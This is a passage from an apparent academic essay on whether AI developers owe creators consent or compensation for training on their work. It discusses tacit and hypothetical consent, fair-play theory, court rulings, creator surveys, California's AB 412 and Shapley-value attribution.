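An obvious reply is that the developers are responsible. They choose the training corpus, and a journalist or a court can ask them to explain the choice. Bozenhard answers that responsibility may then be spread across too many people. That can happen in a large company, but hundreds of people also work on a film, and we still hold the studio responsible if the script is plagiarised.

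Small children are a problem for the argument too. A three-year-old who learns to draw by copying picture books can't explain her influences or deserve blame for them, yet nobody thinks she needs the illustrators' permission. Bozenhard could reply that the child will become responsible later, or that she is a person and a model is not, but then responsibility alone no longer explains the difference between human learning and model training.

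It is also unclear why a model's lack of responsibility should create a duty to ask creators. Even if the novelist agreed to training, the model would be no more able to answer for its influences. Bozenhard acknowledges that he has yet to work out what property right could follow from inspirational responsibility. So far, the idea gives a reason to worry about art that nobody answers for, but not a reason to think that creators can refuse.

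### Whether publishing counts as consent

Goetze's appeal to expectations seems the most promising of these arguments, because it explains how someone can welcome human readers and still object to AI training. But it makes a creator's claim depend on what she could have expected when she published. Mustafa Suleyman's remark that content on the open web has been "freeware" since the 1990s is about those expectations. If everyone understood that anybody could use such content for any purpose, creators tacitly consented by publishing it.

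Conduct can amount to consent. Suppose the chair of a residents' meeting proposes moving the next one to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, she can assume they agree, because they heard the question, knew what silence would mean and could easily have objected. She can't assume the same about a resident who had already left.

Someone who blogged in 2009 is more like the resident who had gone home. She knew that strangers would read her posts and that search engines would index them, but she had no reason to expect that they would be used to train chatbots, which became popular only in late 2022. For most of the blog's life, she also could not have used robots.txt to tell OpenAI not to collect her posts.

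Defenders can reply that people who publish accept some uses they cannot foresee. A politician who gave a speech in 1985 has no complaint if people now quote it on the internet. Some creators also gave very broad permission in writing. The MIT licence, which is common in open-source software, lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice with copies of it. A programmer who chose that licence has come much closer to agreeing to AI training than a blogger who published posts without any licence. She might still object if a model reproduced her code without the notice.

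The designer Louie Mantia argues in *Training AI* (2024) that making a work public leaves people free to access it but not to use it. He was replying to the technology writer John Gruber, who thought it fair for companies to use public data unless its owner opts out. Mantia adds that people constantly post things they do not own. If a fan uploads a chapter of a novel, that can hardly count as the novelist's consent.

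Creators' early silence about the law is also weak evidence that they agreed to it. Craig describes how a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended a copyright exception in 2019 for analysing works by computer. Very few witnesses had opposed the idea, though one publisher said it would turn authors and publishers into unpaid suppliers to technology companies. Most creators had presumably not heard of the proposal, and people could not yet ask a chatbot to write a short story.

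The case for tacit consent is stronger for work published since 2023, because many creators now know that companies may train on it. But tacit consent also requires a reasonable way to refuse. The novelist may be unable to edit her host's robots.txt file, and if she stops publishing online, she loses her readers. Knowing about a risk does not mean agreeing to it, just as someone who locks a bicycle outside a station knows it may be stolen but does not consent to the theft.

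Many creators have refused to let AI train on their work. Brown, Lamb and Byl (2025), in *Don't train your model on my novel*, found that a sizeable minority of recent novels had a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training, though they think these statements probably have no legal force. The blogger giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, discusses a similar notice from Penguin Random House and criticises publishers for acting as if they already had a right to control learning. Even if giovanh is right, a book whose copyright page forbids training is poor evidence that its author tacitly agreed to it. If conduct can show consent, it can also show refusal, and Hutiri and colleagues describe other creators who have put up paywalls, taken work offline or used tools meant to spoil the training data.

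Surveys suggest that the general understanding Suleyman describes did not exist. *FicSim* cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96 percent of authors opposed the use of their work for AI training without explicit consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 4 percent of the public thought companies should be able to train on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 31 percent of people who work on AI and language technology.

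The Authors Guild campaigns on this issue, so its respondents may have been more hostile than other authors. The surveys also do not measure how many people would agree if a company asked them or offered to pay. But a social contract needs most of the people it binds to accept its terms, and most respondents to these surveys evidently do not accept them.

### Legal permission and moral permission

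A court can rule that a developer needed no permission without settling whether it should have asked. Telling a roomful of strangers what a friend has posted about her divorce is legal, but doing it without asking her may still be wrong. Conversely, a museum might infringe copyright by putting an old soldier's letters online when nobody can trace his heirs, but few people would think that wrong.

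In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on AI training within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The authors had argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. Anthropic later settled the case.

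In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors offered too little evidence that AI harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

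Chhabria also did not believe that requiring permission would deprive the public of a useful technology. He thought companies that expected to earn billions from AI would find a way to pay copyright owners if they needed the works as much as they said. On this reasoning, a large public benefit weakens the case for excusing developers from asking, because it means they can afford to pay.

These rulings do not bind other American judges. In testimony to the US Senate (2025), the law professor Edward Lee counted 44 copyright lawsuits pending against AI companies that July. His article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* attacks the theory of market harm that Chhabria favoured. Lee thinks it would be unconstitutional to count competition from new works that copy nobody as market harm simply because they share a genre with the works used in training.

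A Munich court took a stricter view in November 2025, in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this. It also ruled that the rightsholders had not implicitly consented, because training was not a normal use that they should have expected. This is close to Goetze's reasoning about expectations. But the case concerned lyrics that the models could reproduce, so it is a weaker guide to models that have memorised nothing. The decision was open to appeal.

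The European Union's highest court has not yet ruled on a case about generative AI. In the first such case to reach it, the Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion in November.

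Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But he thought a chatbot could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by fetching articles and reusing them in its answers.

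The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training anyway. It accepts that training involves copying and considers whether the text and data mining exception covers the copies. European law allows an exception only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Szpunar sees no such conflict or prejudice in training. If the judges agree with him, a European developer could train on lawfully accessible works without asking first, though rightsholders could still opt out.

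All of these cases are about what rightsholders can demand. Many countries also give authors themselves legal rights called "moral rights", such as the rights to be named on their work and to object if someone distorts it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examined a set of laws, proposals and official reports on AI and copyright, and found none that applied moral rights to training data. So it is unclear whether a developer violates an author's right to be named by removing bylines from a dataset.

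A novelist who has signed her copyright over to a publisher may have no legal power to refuse to let AI be trained on her book. But on Goetze's view she still has a moral claim to be asked, because she wrote the book and had expectations about how people would use it.

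## Whether a benefit can take the place of consent

Suppose the novelist did have a claim to be asked before a company trained a model on her work. The company did not ask, but she now has a chatbot she finds useful. According to the fourth premise of the reciprocity argument, an adequate return makes the use permissible anyway. Ordinarily it does not. A stranger who washes your car is not entitled to borrow it overnight without asking. But people may sometimes demand a contribution from others, or use their property, without permission, and a defender could try to show that AI training is such a case.

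### Fair play

The fair play principle is meant to explain how people can acquire duties they never agreed to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed it in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict what each may do, those who have followed the rules have a right to expect the same from others who have benefited. John Rawls added conditions in 1964. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone involved, its benefits must depend on nearly everyone cooperating, and cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to free ride by enjoying the benefits without cooperating. Rawls thought anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part.

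The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota that gives each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell stories. For 138 days you sometimes open your window and enjoy it, and then your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up the day, because you might prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the work. He adds that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. The thrower has even less reason to demand it if throwing the books also benefits him, for example as exercise. A company that gives away chatbot accounts to attract paying customers is in much the same position.

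Nozick's reasoning also helps AI companies. Everyone benefits from language and institutions that long-forgotten people created, but he denies that we therefore owe society a general debt that it can collect. If he is right, a developer doesn't owe the public anything merely because its model depends on centuries of writing. A critic who agrees with Nozick has to base any objection on the use of particular people's works.

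Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replies that Nozick's examples are about bystanders. Your neighbours set up the public address system around you, and you could hardly avoid hearing it. In Simmons's own example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well because the tap water has turned yellow. Jones votes against the well and refuses to pay for it, but then fetches water from it every night. He never consented to the scheme, yet he seems to owe his neighbours a share of the cost because he accepted its benefits rather than merely receiving them.

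For Simmons, accepting a benefit means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. We can usually tell whether someone has accepted a benefit that they could easily have avoided, like the water. Acceptance is harder to judge with what he calls "open" benefits, such as police patrols, which people can avoid only by changing how they live. They accept an open benefit only if they understand that it comes from a cooperative scheme and think it is worth what they must contribute in return.

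A novelist who opens a chatbot account has sought out a benefit, as Jones did, but Jones knew that his neighbours had dug the well together. Simmons thinks that people with no common plan and no awareness of cooperating are not part of a cooperative scheme, and most people whose posts trained the chatbot had neither. He also points out that citizens commonly see public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes rather than accept from one another. A chatbot subscriber has even better reason to see herself as a customer. If a company had built the well with bricks from the villagers' garden walls and then sold the water, someone who bought a bucket of it would not owe the company her own wall.

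A painter who refuses to use AI has accepted nothing, so neither Nozick nor Simmons would say she has a duty to contribute.

Some creators do not want AI but cannot easily avoid it. In *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman 2024), a fiction writer complains that it is "in every browser, every search engine" and in Word, which the writer has to use. Simmons would probably treat this as an open benefit that the writer has not accepted. A harder case is a translator who finds the AI suggestions in her software handy but would give them up to keep her work out of the training corpus. She resembles Willie, a tenant in another of Simmons's examples, who enjoys his neighbours' gardening but would rather live among weeds than spend his weekends helping. Simmons denies that Willie is a free rider, though many people would call him one. His reason is that a salesman who works in the same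 streets all day enjoys the gardens just as much, and nobody would expect the salesman to weed.

Klosko (1987) argues in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that Simmons and Nozick make it too easy to escape a duty. He notes that Nozick's examples all involve goods of little value. If neighbours are protecting one another from an invasion, it matters much less whether someone has accepted the protection. For Klosko, merely receiving a good can create a duty to contribute if the good is worth the effort and is indispensable to an acceptable life, as physical security is. If AI were indispensable in this way, even the painter might have to contribute.

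Chatbots do not seem indispensable yet, since half of American users would give up all AI tools for a month for about $11. They are more like public radio, which Klosko (2025) uses in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* as an example of a service people can live without. A station cannot insist that each listener pay $10 a month, even if it would close if too few paid.

A defender might instead point to national security, or to medicines that researchers discover with AI. If a country could not defend itself without training models on its citizens' work, Klosko's argument would have some force against all three creators. But it would justify only the training needed for defence, and it is hard to see why defence would require a painter's watercolours or a commercial image generator.

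### Taking a contribution that someone owes

Even if the novelist has a duty to contribute, it doesn't follow that a company may take her work. Nozick distinguishes having an obligation from someone else having the right to enforce it. If you have driven a neighbour to the airport several times, she may owe you a favour, but that doesn't entitle you to borrow her bicycle without asking.

A defender could reply that this contribution places almost no burden on the novelist. Copying her blog takes none of her time, and leaving it out would not noticeably reduce the competition she faces from AI-written books. Simmons thinks people owe a share of the burden in proportion to their share of the benefit, so a modest benefit might be enough to justify so small a burden. This is a good answer to Nozick's worry about giving up a whole day, but it does not explain why the company should choose what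 she contributes.

Klosko's 2025 article discusses who should choose how a benefit is repaid. In one example, Clara's neighbours trim the trees in her street, which she likes, and then demand that she paint the firehouse red. Even if the effort of painting is no greater than the benefit she received, the demand is unfair because the neighbours chose their own job and gave her no say in hers. In another example, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help but bakes them cakes each week, which seems a good way to repay them. The novelist might say that her monthly subscription is the same kind of repayment.

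Klosko accepts that people often have this freedom when a group can withhold the benefit. If John and the path-cleaners cannot agree on whether cakes are enough, he should run somewhere else. An AI company could similarly give accounts only to people who license their work for training. That would be a genuine exchange, and the novelist could decide whether an account was worth licensing her work. The scheme would be awkward to administer, and the company would turn away customers over works that individually add almost nothing to the model. But because the company could exclude her, it is harder to argue that it has to take her work without asking.

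Klosko thinks people must follow the rules when the good is indispensable and nobody can withhold it. His example is Alicia, who would rather make films about the army than do her military service. She may honestly overestimate what her films are worth, because people tend to judge their own contributions generously. But the people who demand contributions have the same bias, so Klosko thinks citizens should settle such disagreements democratically. An AI developer also has this bias when it provides the benefit, chooses the contribution and decides that the exchange is fair, but there is no democratic vote to correct its judgment.

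In Hart's version, the people who cooperated have the right to enforce the duty. For AI training, those people would presumably be the other creators in the corpus, most of whom have not asked the company to collect anything on their behalf.

### What creators would have said

A defender could argue that the company did not need to ask because the novelist would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to such arguments in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

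The example fits training data rather well. A blogger in 2015 might have let a company analyse all her posts for $10 because she did not know they could help train a commercial chatbot. It is unclear whether we should ask what she would have said then or what she would say now.

Creators' own answers change in this way. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* describes a software engineer who was fairly comfortable with AI learning from his code because the tools were still weak, but who would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job. A novelist in the same study did not mind training on work she had sold, but worried about AI eventually writing a novel that did not sound computer-generated. By 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about a fifth of sales in one large sample of self-published novels, so she might now refuse.

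The answer also depends on the terms of the agreement. Hutiri and colleagues object that agreeing to training is a single choice that covers every later use of the model. A singer might let a music teacher, but not an advertising agency, use her recordings, and she cannot express this by saying yes or no to training. They propose that AI systems also check a creator's conditions each time a user requests something that draws on the creator's work. A defender who relies on hypothetical consent needs to say which of these possible agreements the creator would have made.

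Dworkin accepted that an imagined agreement can help show that an arrangement is fair. But then the fairness of the terms justifies the arrangement, and the imagined consent adds nothing. A defender of the reciprocity argument would still have to argue that access to AI is an adequate return.

Hypothetical consent does count in an emergency operation. If an ambulance brings in an unconscious man who is bleeding to death, surgeons may operate without his consent because he can't give it, he will die if they wait, the operation is for his own good, and almost everyone in his position would want it. Once he wakes up, they have to ask him about further treatment.

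Even in an emergency, a known refusal can defeat the presumption of consent. In 1979 a Canadian doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman who was carrying a card saying that she refused blood on religious grounds. The transfusion may well have saved her life. She sued, and an Ontario court awarded her $20,000 in *Malette v. Shulman*. An appeal court upheld the decision in 1990. A notice on a novel's copyright page forbidding AI training is a much less serious matter, but it also makes it hard to claim that the author would have agreed.

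Whether developers could have asked for consent depends on the creator. A company that buys a printed novel can find the publisher's name on the copyright page. For the *FicSim* dataset, researchers wrote individually to fan fiction authors. But a developer may have no way of finding someone who answered a plumbing question under a pseudonym in 2009 and never came back.

When people can identify one another in advance, Nozick sees a reason to negotiate first rather than compensate afterwards. No convincing theory settles the right price for an exchange that benefits both sides, so he thinks the two sides should usually decide for themselves. This is a good reason to approach publishers and well-known authors. It is less useful for the anonymous plumber, but we can't infer what he would have said from being unable to ask him. The surgeons can rely on the fact that almost everyone wants to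 survive, whereas 96 percent of the authors in the Authors Guild survey opposed training without explicit consent.

Developers also had more time than the surgeons. They could have trained on public domain books and licensed material while they looked for a way to ask other creators. Their models might have been worse, or a competitor might have gotten ahead, but no creator would have died because of the delay. A company that could not have asked a creator before training its first model may be able to ask before it trains the next.

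### Harmless trespass

Training on a creator's work without permission may wrong the creator even if it leaves them no worse off. Arthur Ripstein's article *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) contains a well-known example that supports this view. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He brings his own clean sheets and leaves no trace, so you lose nothing and may never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger has still wronged you, because you are entitled to decide who uses your home.

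If the stranger also mended a dripping tap before he left, you might be glad, but you would probably still want to change the locks. The repair wouldn't give him a right to have been there. If a creator's claim to control training is like a householder's claim to control her bedroom, the developer likewise cannot gain permission after the fact by offering a free chatbot.

A published blog differs from a bedroom because the novelist invited strangers to read it, and people can use it without getting in one another's way. A closer comparison might be a private garden that its owner opens to the public. Visitors may walk around it, but a film company that shot an advert there at dawn without asking would have exceeded the invitation, even if it damaged nothing. But someone who thinks the invitation covered filming will see no wrong. Ripstein's argument therefore cannot establish that creators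 have a claim to be asked. It supports the narrower point that, if they do have one, a company can violate it without making them worse off.

A defender could grant this and say the wrong is small. Most people would forgive the stranger if he had entered the house to put out a fire. A large enough benefit can justify overriding someone's claim, but it does not show that the claim never existed or that the person gave permission.

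### Breaking into a cabin

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described such a case in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin and breaks a window to get in. She stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would agree that she may do this. But the cabin and its contents still belong to the owner, so she should pay him for what she used.

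American courts have reached similar conclusions. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

The cabin case is more promising for a defender of AI training than the operation case, because the hiker may break in even if the cabin's owner would have refused. If AI will save enough lives by speeding up medical research, perhaps developers may also override authors who object.

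But the hiker has no other shelter and no way to reach the owner, and she takes only what she needs to survive. Training a general chatbot is not very similar, because a developer can choose among sources, contact many rightsholders and release its model later. Possible medical benefits would justify using research papers much more readily than romance novels. Even in a real emergency, asking may be practical. In March 2020, government science advisers asked publishers to open their coronavirus papers to computer analysis, and many publishers agreed within days.

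A defender might reply that delay also leads to deaths, since it postpones the treatments a better model could help discover. That may be true, although nobody could have known in advance which works such a model would need. If the argument succeeds, the developer is in the hiker's position and owes payment for what it took. The hiker could not settle her debt by telling the owner that he, like anyone else, was welcome to join her hiking club. So if training is like the cabin case, the comparison supports a liability rule.

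### Decisions that a society makes together

The strongest reply to the consent objection is that a society, rather than a company acting on its own judgment, can make this kind of decision for its members. Governments tax people who would rather not pay, and taxpayers mostly get back roads, courts and schools rather than money. A woman who voted against a new library still has to help pay for it. If taxation is legitimate, a benefit can sometimes take the place of both individual consent and cash.

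Klosko's reason for accepting such decisions is that people disagree about what is fair, nobody can reliably prove the others wrong, and some matters need a common policy. Treating people as equals then means giving each of them a vote and a chance to argue their case. A creator who loses a vote on AI training has a weaker complaint than one who was never consulted.

American property law has a close parallel to the reciprocity argument. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means money. But many laws limit what people can do with their property, and the government pays them nothing for it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave one explanation in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). An earlier law had required neighbouring coal mines each to leave a wall of coal standing at their boundary, to keep the miners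 next door safe if one mine flooded. Each owner lost some coal and gained protection from the other's wall. Holmes said that the law had secured "an average reciprocity of advantage".

Planning rules work in a similar way. A homeowner can't open a nightclub in her house, but she benefits because her neighbours can't either. It is enough that the rule applies generally and that the people it burdens also tend to benefit, so nobody calculates whether each owner comes out ahead. A defender could argue that AI training works the same way, because each of us gives up control over what we have posted and gets tools that depend on what everyone else has posted.

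Holmes himself kept the idea narrow. The law in the Mahon case stopped a coal company from mining under houses if the ground would sink, although the company had kept the right to do so when it sold the land. The law burdened the company for the householders' benefit, and the Court ruled that it went too far without compensation.

The judges disagreed about a similar problem in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower on top. The majority held that the city owed no compensation, partly because the owner also benefited from the preservation of the city's landmarks. William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the landmark law, unlike ordinary planning rules, singled out about 400 buildings from more than a million, so their owners paid for something that everyone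 enjoyed.

People who don't create for a living are like the homeowners. Someone who has posted a few restaurant reviews gives up little and may get a lot of use from a chatbot. Illustrators and translators are more like the owner of Grand Central, because they contribute much more and many have lost work to the tools. A benefit that holds only on average is a poor justification when the same people can expect to lose every time, so a law that permits training on this basis would probably have to compensate them separately.

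*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives the defender even less support. To keep prices up, a federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and the government argued that the growers gained from the higher prices. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the raisins and had to pay for them, and that the growers' general gains from the programme did not count as payment. But training is more like a restriction on use than a seizure, because the novelist can still sell her book, whereas a grower cannot sell raisins she has handed over. All of these cases are about what a government may do with property, so they are only analogies for AI companies and copyright.

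The argument from collective decisions therefore requires a public body with authority over the people concerned to make the decision, after creators have had a chance to object. The benefits must also reach roughly the people who give something up, and the law must guarantee those benefits. A mine owner could count on his neighbour's wall because the law required it, but a chatbot company can raise its prices or close accounts whenever it likes. A legislature could address this by requiring free public access or the release of model weights in return for permission to train.

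Existing laws meet only some of these requirements. Japan's parliament passed a copyright exception for computer analysis in 2018 and Singapore's passed one in 2021, so elected bodies did decide the matter, but they did so before ChatGPT existed. Neither law requires companies to give anything back, and American fair use doesn't either.

Another problem is that a training corpus includes works from all over the world, but a blogger in Nairobi cannot vote in Tokyo or Washington. Simmons says that no acceptable theory of political obligation could require foreigners to do their part in another country's schemes. A defender could reply that copyright comes from national laws, so a Kenyan author has only the rights in Japan that Japanese law gives her. That is a good answer to a legal claim, but a weak one if she has a moral claim to be asked, since that would not depend on where the developer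 keeps its computers.

Finally, a majority must be entitled to make the decision. Most people think a parliament may tax a novelist's income, but few think it may order her to write a speech for the prime minister. Training AI on her work takes neither her money nor her time, and her objection to it might be closer to an objection to the tax or to the order, depending on how personal the work is.

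### What creators say about permission

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* reports hour-long interviews with seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers, recruited through personal contacts and the freelance platform Fiverr. Almost all wanted to be asked before a company trained AI on their work. They also wanted to know how the company would use the work and for how long. The few who thought consent unnecessary were employees who said their employer owned what they made.

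Asking people for consent is not always enough. One programmer said that his company could do whatever it wanted with his code, so employees could not really refuse. An employee in that position may agree only to protect her job. The researchers suggest that bodies such as works councils, which represent employees in some European countries, could negotiate for them, though few of the people they interviewed belonged to a union.

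One participant, a product designer in France, did not really mind AI training on the designs he made for work, but said he would be "mad" if it used his personal projects, and that he would never want anyone to profit from them. He also worried that a far-right group might use a model trained on his work to generate images. More money would not resolve either complaint. A right to refuse would resolve the first, and limits on how people use the model might resolve the second.

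Lamb and colleagues found stronger opposition. In May 2024 they surveyed 137 people who had ever earned money from fiction. They recruited through writers' online groups and the first author's social media account, and respondents passed the invitation on. Because the first author is openly queer and disabled, people who shared these characteristics were heavily overrepresented. The researchers therefore compared 54 writers who were both queer and disabled with 75 others. So far, they have analysed the written answers of 16 writers from the first group in detail.

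Seventy-two percent of the 54 expected AI to have a very negative effect, compared with 52 percent of the others. Their median income from writing was also lower, at about $700 a year against $3,000. Lamb and colleagues found that the 16 all sided with the writers suing AI companies. This group is small and unusual, and AI has improved a great deal since they gave their views, but objections to unauthorised training don't depend on how well the model writes.

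Payment would answer some of their objections. Even the two writers least hostile to AI thought companies should compensate people for training on their work, and one wrote that "if you want to use copyrighted works, you have to pay for them". Access to AI would be worth much less to this group than cash. One novelist explained, "I would not buy a machine that would eat my ice cream for me." Only three of the 54 had ever used AI for writing or related tasks, and most said they would not do so under any circumstances.

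The refusal statements that Brown and colleagues studied are a different kind of evidence because they were unprompted. They appear in many genres, in both self-published and traditionally published novels, and typically also declare that the book's text was written without generative AI. Brown and colleagues think the statements both show that authors want to keep their work out of training and give authors a way to act together. A statement in a self-published book presumably expresses the author's wishes, but in a traditionally published book, the publisher may have added it to protect a licence it hopes to sell. In that case, the statement could be an invitation to negotiate.

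Some writers object to AI-written fiction itself. Several writers in Lamb and colleagues' study called it "soulless", because they value fiction as one person's deliberate attempt to tell others something about their own life. They would object to a novel-writing machine even if every author whose work it was trained on had agreed and been paid generously.

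## What one author's share would be and whether it would reach the author

If an AI company decided to pay creators in money instead of access, it would first have to find out whether the novelist's work was in its corpus. It would also have to decide how much the work was worth and establish whether the money belonged to her or her publisher.

### Finding out whose works are in a corpus

Nobody keeps a complete register of creative works. Most blog posts, photographs and forum answers are not on any official list, and many lose their bylines before training.

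California's legislators have argued since 2025 about how much they can expect developers to find out about the works they train on. AB 412, a bill introduced by State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers of generative AI to document the registered copyrighted works in their training data and give owners a way to check whether a particular work is among them, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412* (2026). Existing state law requires only a high-level summary of the training data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The novelist could learn from such a summary that a corpus contains copyrighted books, but not whether hers is one of them.

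Bauer-Kahan's case for the bill starts from consent. She told a committee that developers who train on copyrighted material from the internet do not get the owner's consent, and that the owner "often has no way of knowing", according to the Daily Journal's *California lawmakers push AI regulation bill amid industry backlash*. In a hearing transcript on CalMatters, she says the bill would not require developers to pay anyone and would not change copyright law. One supporter's newsletter post, *standing strong*, says creators filled a conference hall at Stanford University in December 2025 and went back to Sacramento the next June to support the bill. They have a good point, whatever one thinks of payment, because an author who does not know that a company has used her book cannot object or ask to be paid.

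The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that developers could not comply with the bill. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works for a developer to check against, and owners can register some works, such as proprietary software, without letting the public see them. The open web mixes registered images with images that anyone may use, often with nothing to tell them apart. EFF expects the burden to strengthen the largest companies. In EFF's letter to the legislature, Alajaji (2026) also argued that federal law may prevent states from acting here, and that the many pending lawsuits show that owners are not powerless. But suing to find out whether a book is in a corpus is expensive.

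In 2025 Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that answer part of EFF's objection. They require developers to make only a "reasonable effort" to identify works, and they exempt developers who publish all their data. The task is also far easier if the novelist hands over her novel, because a developer can then search its corpus for matching text instead of naming the owner of every file. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. The latest vote listed in LegiScan's *CA AB412*, on 3 August, put the bill on the suspense file, where legislators hold bills that would cost the state money until they decide which to advance.

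The settlement of the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic gives some idea of what it costs to identify copyright owners. The administrator collected contact details from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and companies such as Amazon. It sent notices that were not returned as undeliverable to possible owners of 99.5 percent of the 482,460 listed books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The administrator's estimated expenses, which also cover processing the claims, were about $15 million, or $31 per book. At that rate, handling the 3.87 billion documents in the training mix of Olmo 3 would cost about $120 billion. The listed books were also easy cases, since each had a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent and an entry at the Copyright Office,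 neither of which a plumber's forum answer has.

Even a company that knew every owner would have to decide what counts as using a work. If a fan's upload is the only copy of a chapter in the corpus, the novelist should presumably get the credit, although the web address is the fan's. If a 1,000-word review quotes 200 words of the novel, both the reviewer and the novelist have a claim. A plot summary may contain the novelist's characters but none of her sentences. Wührl and colleagues point out that a journalist's scoop needs credit and a common fact such as "grass is green" does not, but that many cases in between are unclear.

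### Valuing a work by leaving it out

Once the company knows what it has used, it could train the model again without the novel and measure how much worse the new model is. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes this as the leave-one-out method. It measures the novel's marginal value directly but requires a complete training run for every work. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models, and that difference could easily be larger than the effect of one novel.

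Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For any passage, software can calculate the gradient, which gives the small change to each of the model's weights that would make the passage more likely. If the change that helps the model predict the novel would also make a particular chatbot answer more likely, the novel gets a high score for that answer. If the two changes have little in common, the score is close to zero. The calculation takes much less computation than training a new model, but it is an approximation that gets less reliable as the change to the corpus gets larger.

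Both methods have trouble with works that can replace each other. Suppose two plumbers have each written a guide to fixing a leaking tap, and both guides are in the corpus. A model trained on either guide is worth 10, and so is a model trained on both, because the second guide adds nothing new. Leaving out one guide doesn't change the model's value, so each guide has a leave-one-out value of 0. Paying by that method would give both plumbers nothing, even though the model would be worthless without their guides.

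### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way round this problem in 1953. Applied to a training corpus, his method adds the works one at a time and measures how much each one contributes. A work's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order in which the works could be added.

| Order | Added by guide A | Added by guide B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 0 |
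| B first, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

For a corpus of n works, the value of work i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

S is a set of works that does not include i, |S| is the number of works in it, and V(S) is what a model trained on S would be worth. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the works in S come before i in a random order, and the second is the amount that i adds to S. For guide A, S is either empty or contains only guide B, each with probability one half. Guide A's value is therefore ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 5.

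*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this a natural way to divide a fund. The values add up to the worth of the whole, works that contribute equally get equal amounts, a work that never adds anything gets nothing, and values for separate tasks can be added together. Leave-one-out lacks the first property, since it would have paid out none of the 10.

Paying by Shapley value can still reward duplication. If plumber B posts a second copy of his guide under another name, there are three interchangeable guides worth 3.33 each, and he collects 6.67 without writing anything new. The company would have to find the duplicates before calculating the shares.

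The result also changes a great deal if the developer counts as a contributor. Suppose a model is worth 10 and cannot exist without the developer's computers. If any one of 100 interchangeable works would be enough to train it, the developer's Shapley value is about 9.9, and the works share the other 0.1. If the model needs all 100 works, the developer gets about 0.1 and the works share 9.9. A real corpus is somewhere in between, because a developer can do without almost any single work but not without most of them. The formula therefore cannot be used to calculate how much of a chatbot's value is due to creators until someone estimates what models trained on thousands of different selections of works would be worth.

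Someone also has to choose V, the measure of a model's worth. If V is the model's score in a mathematics exam, textbooks do well and novels get almost nothing. If V is revenue, the company has to guess what customers would have paid for models it never built. *ANML* (2026) makes a similar complaint about scientific data, arguing that Shapley methods assume one fixed measure, such as accuracy, even though the value of a contribution depends on the field.

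### What attribution costs and how accurate it is

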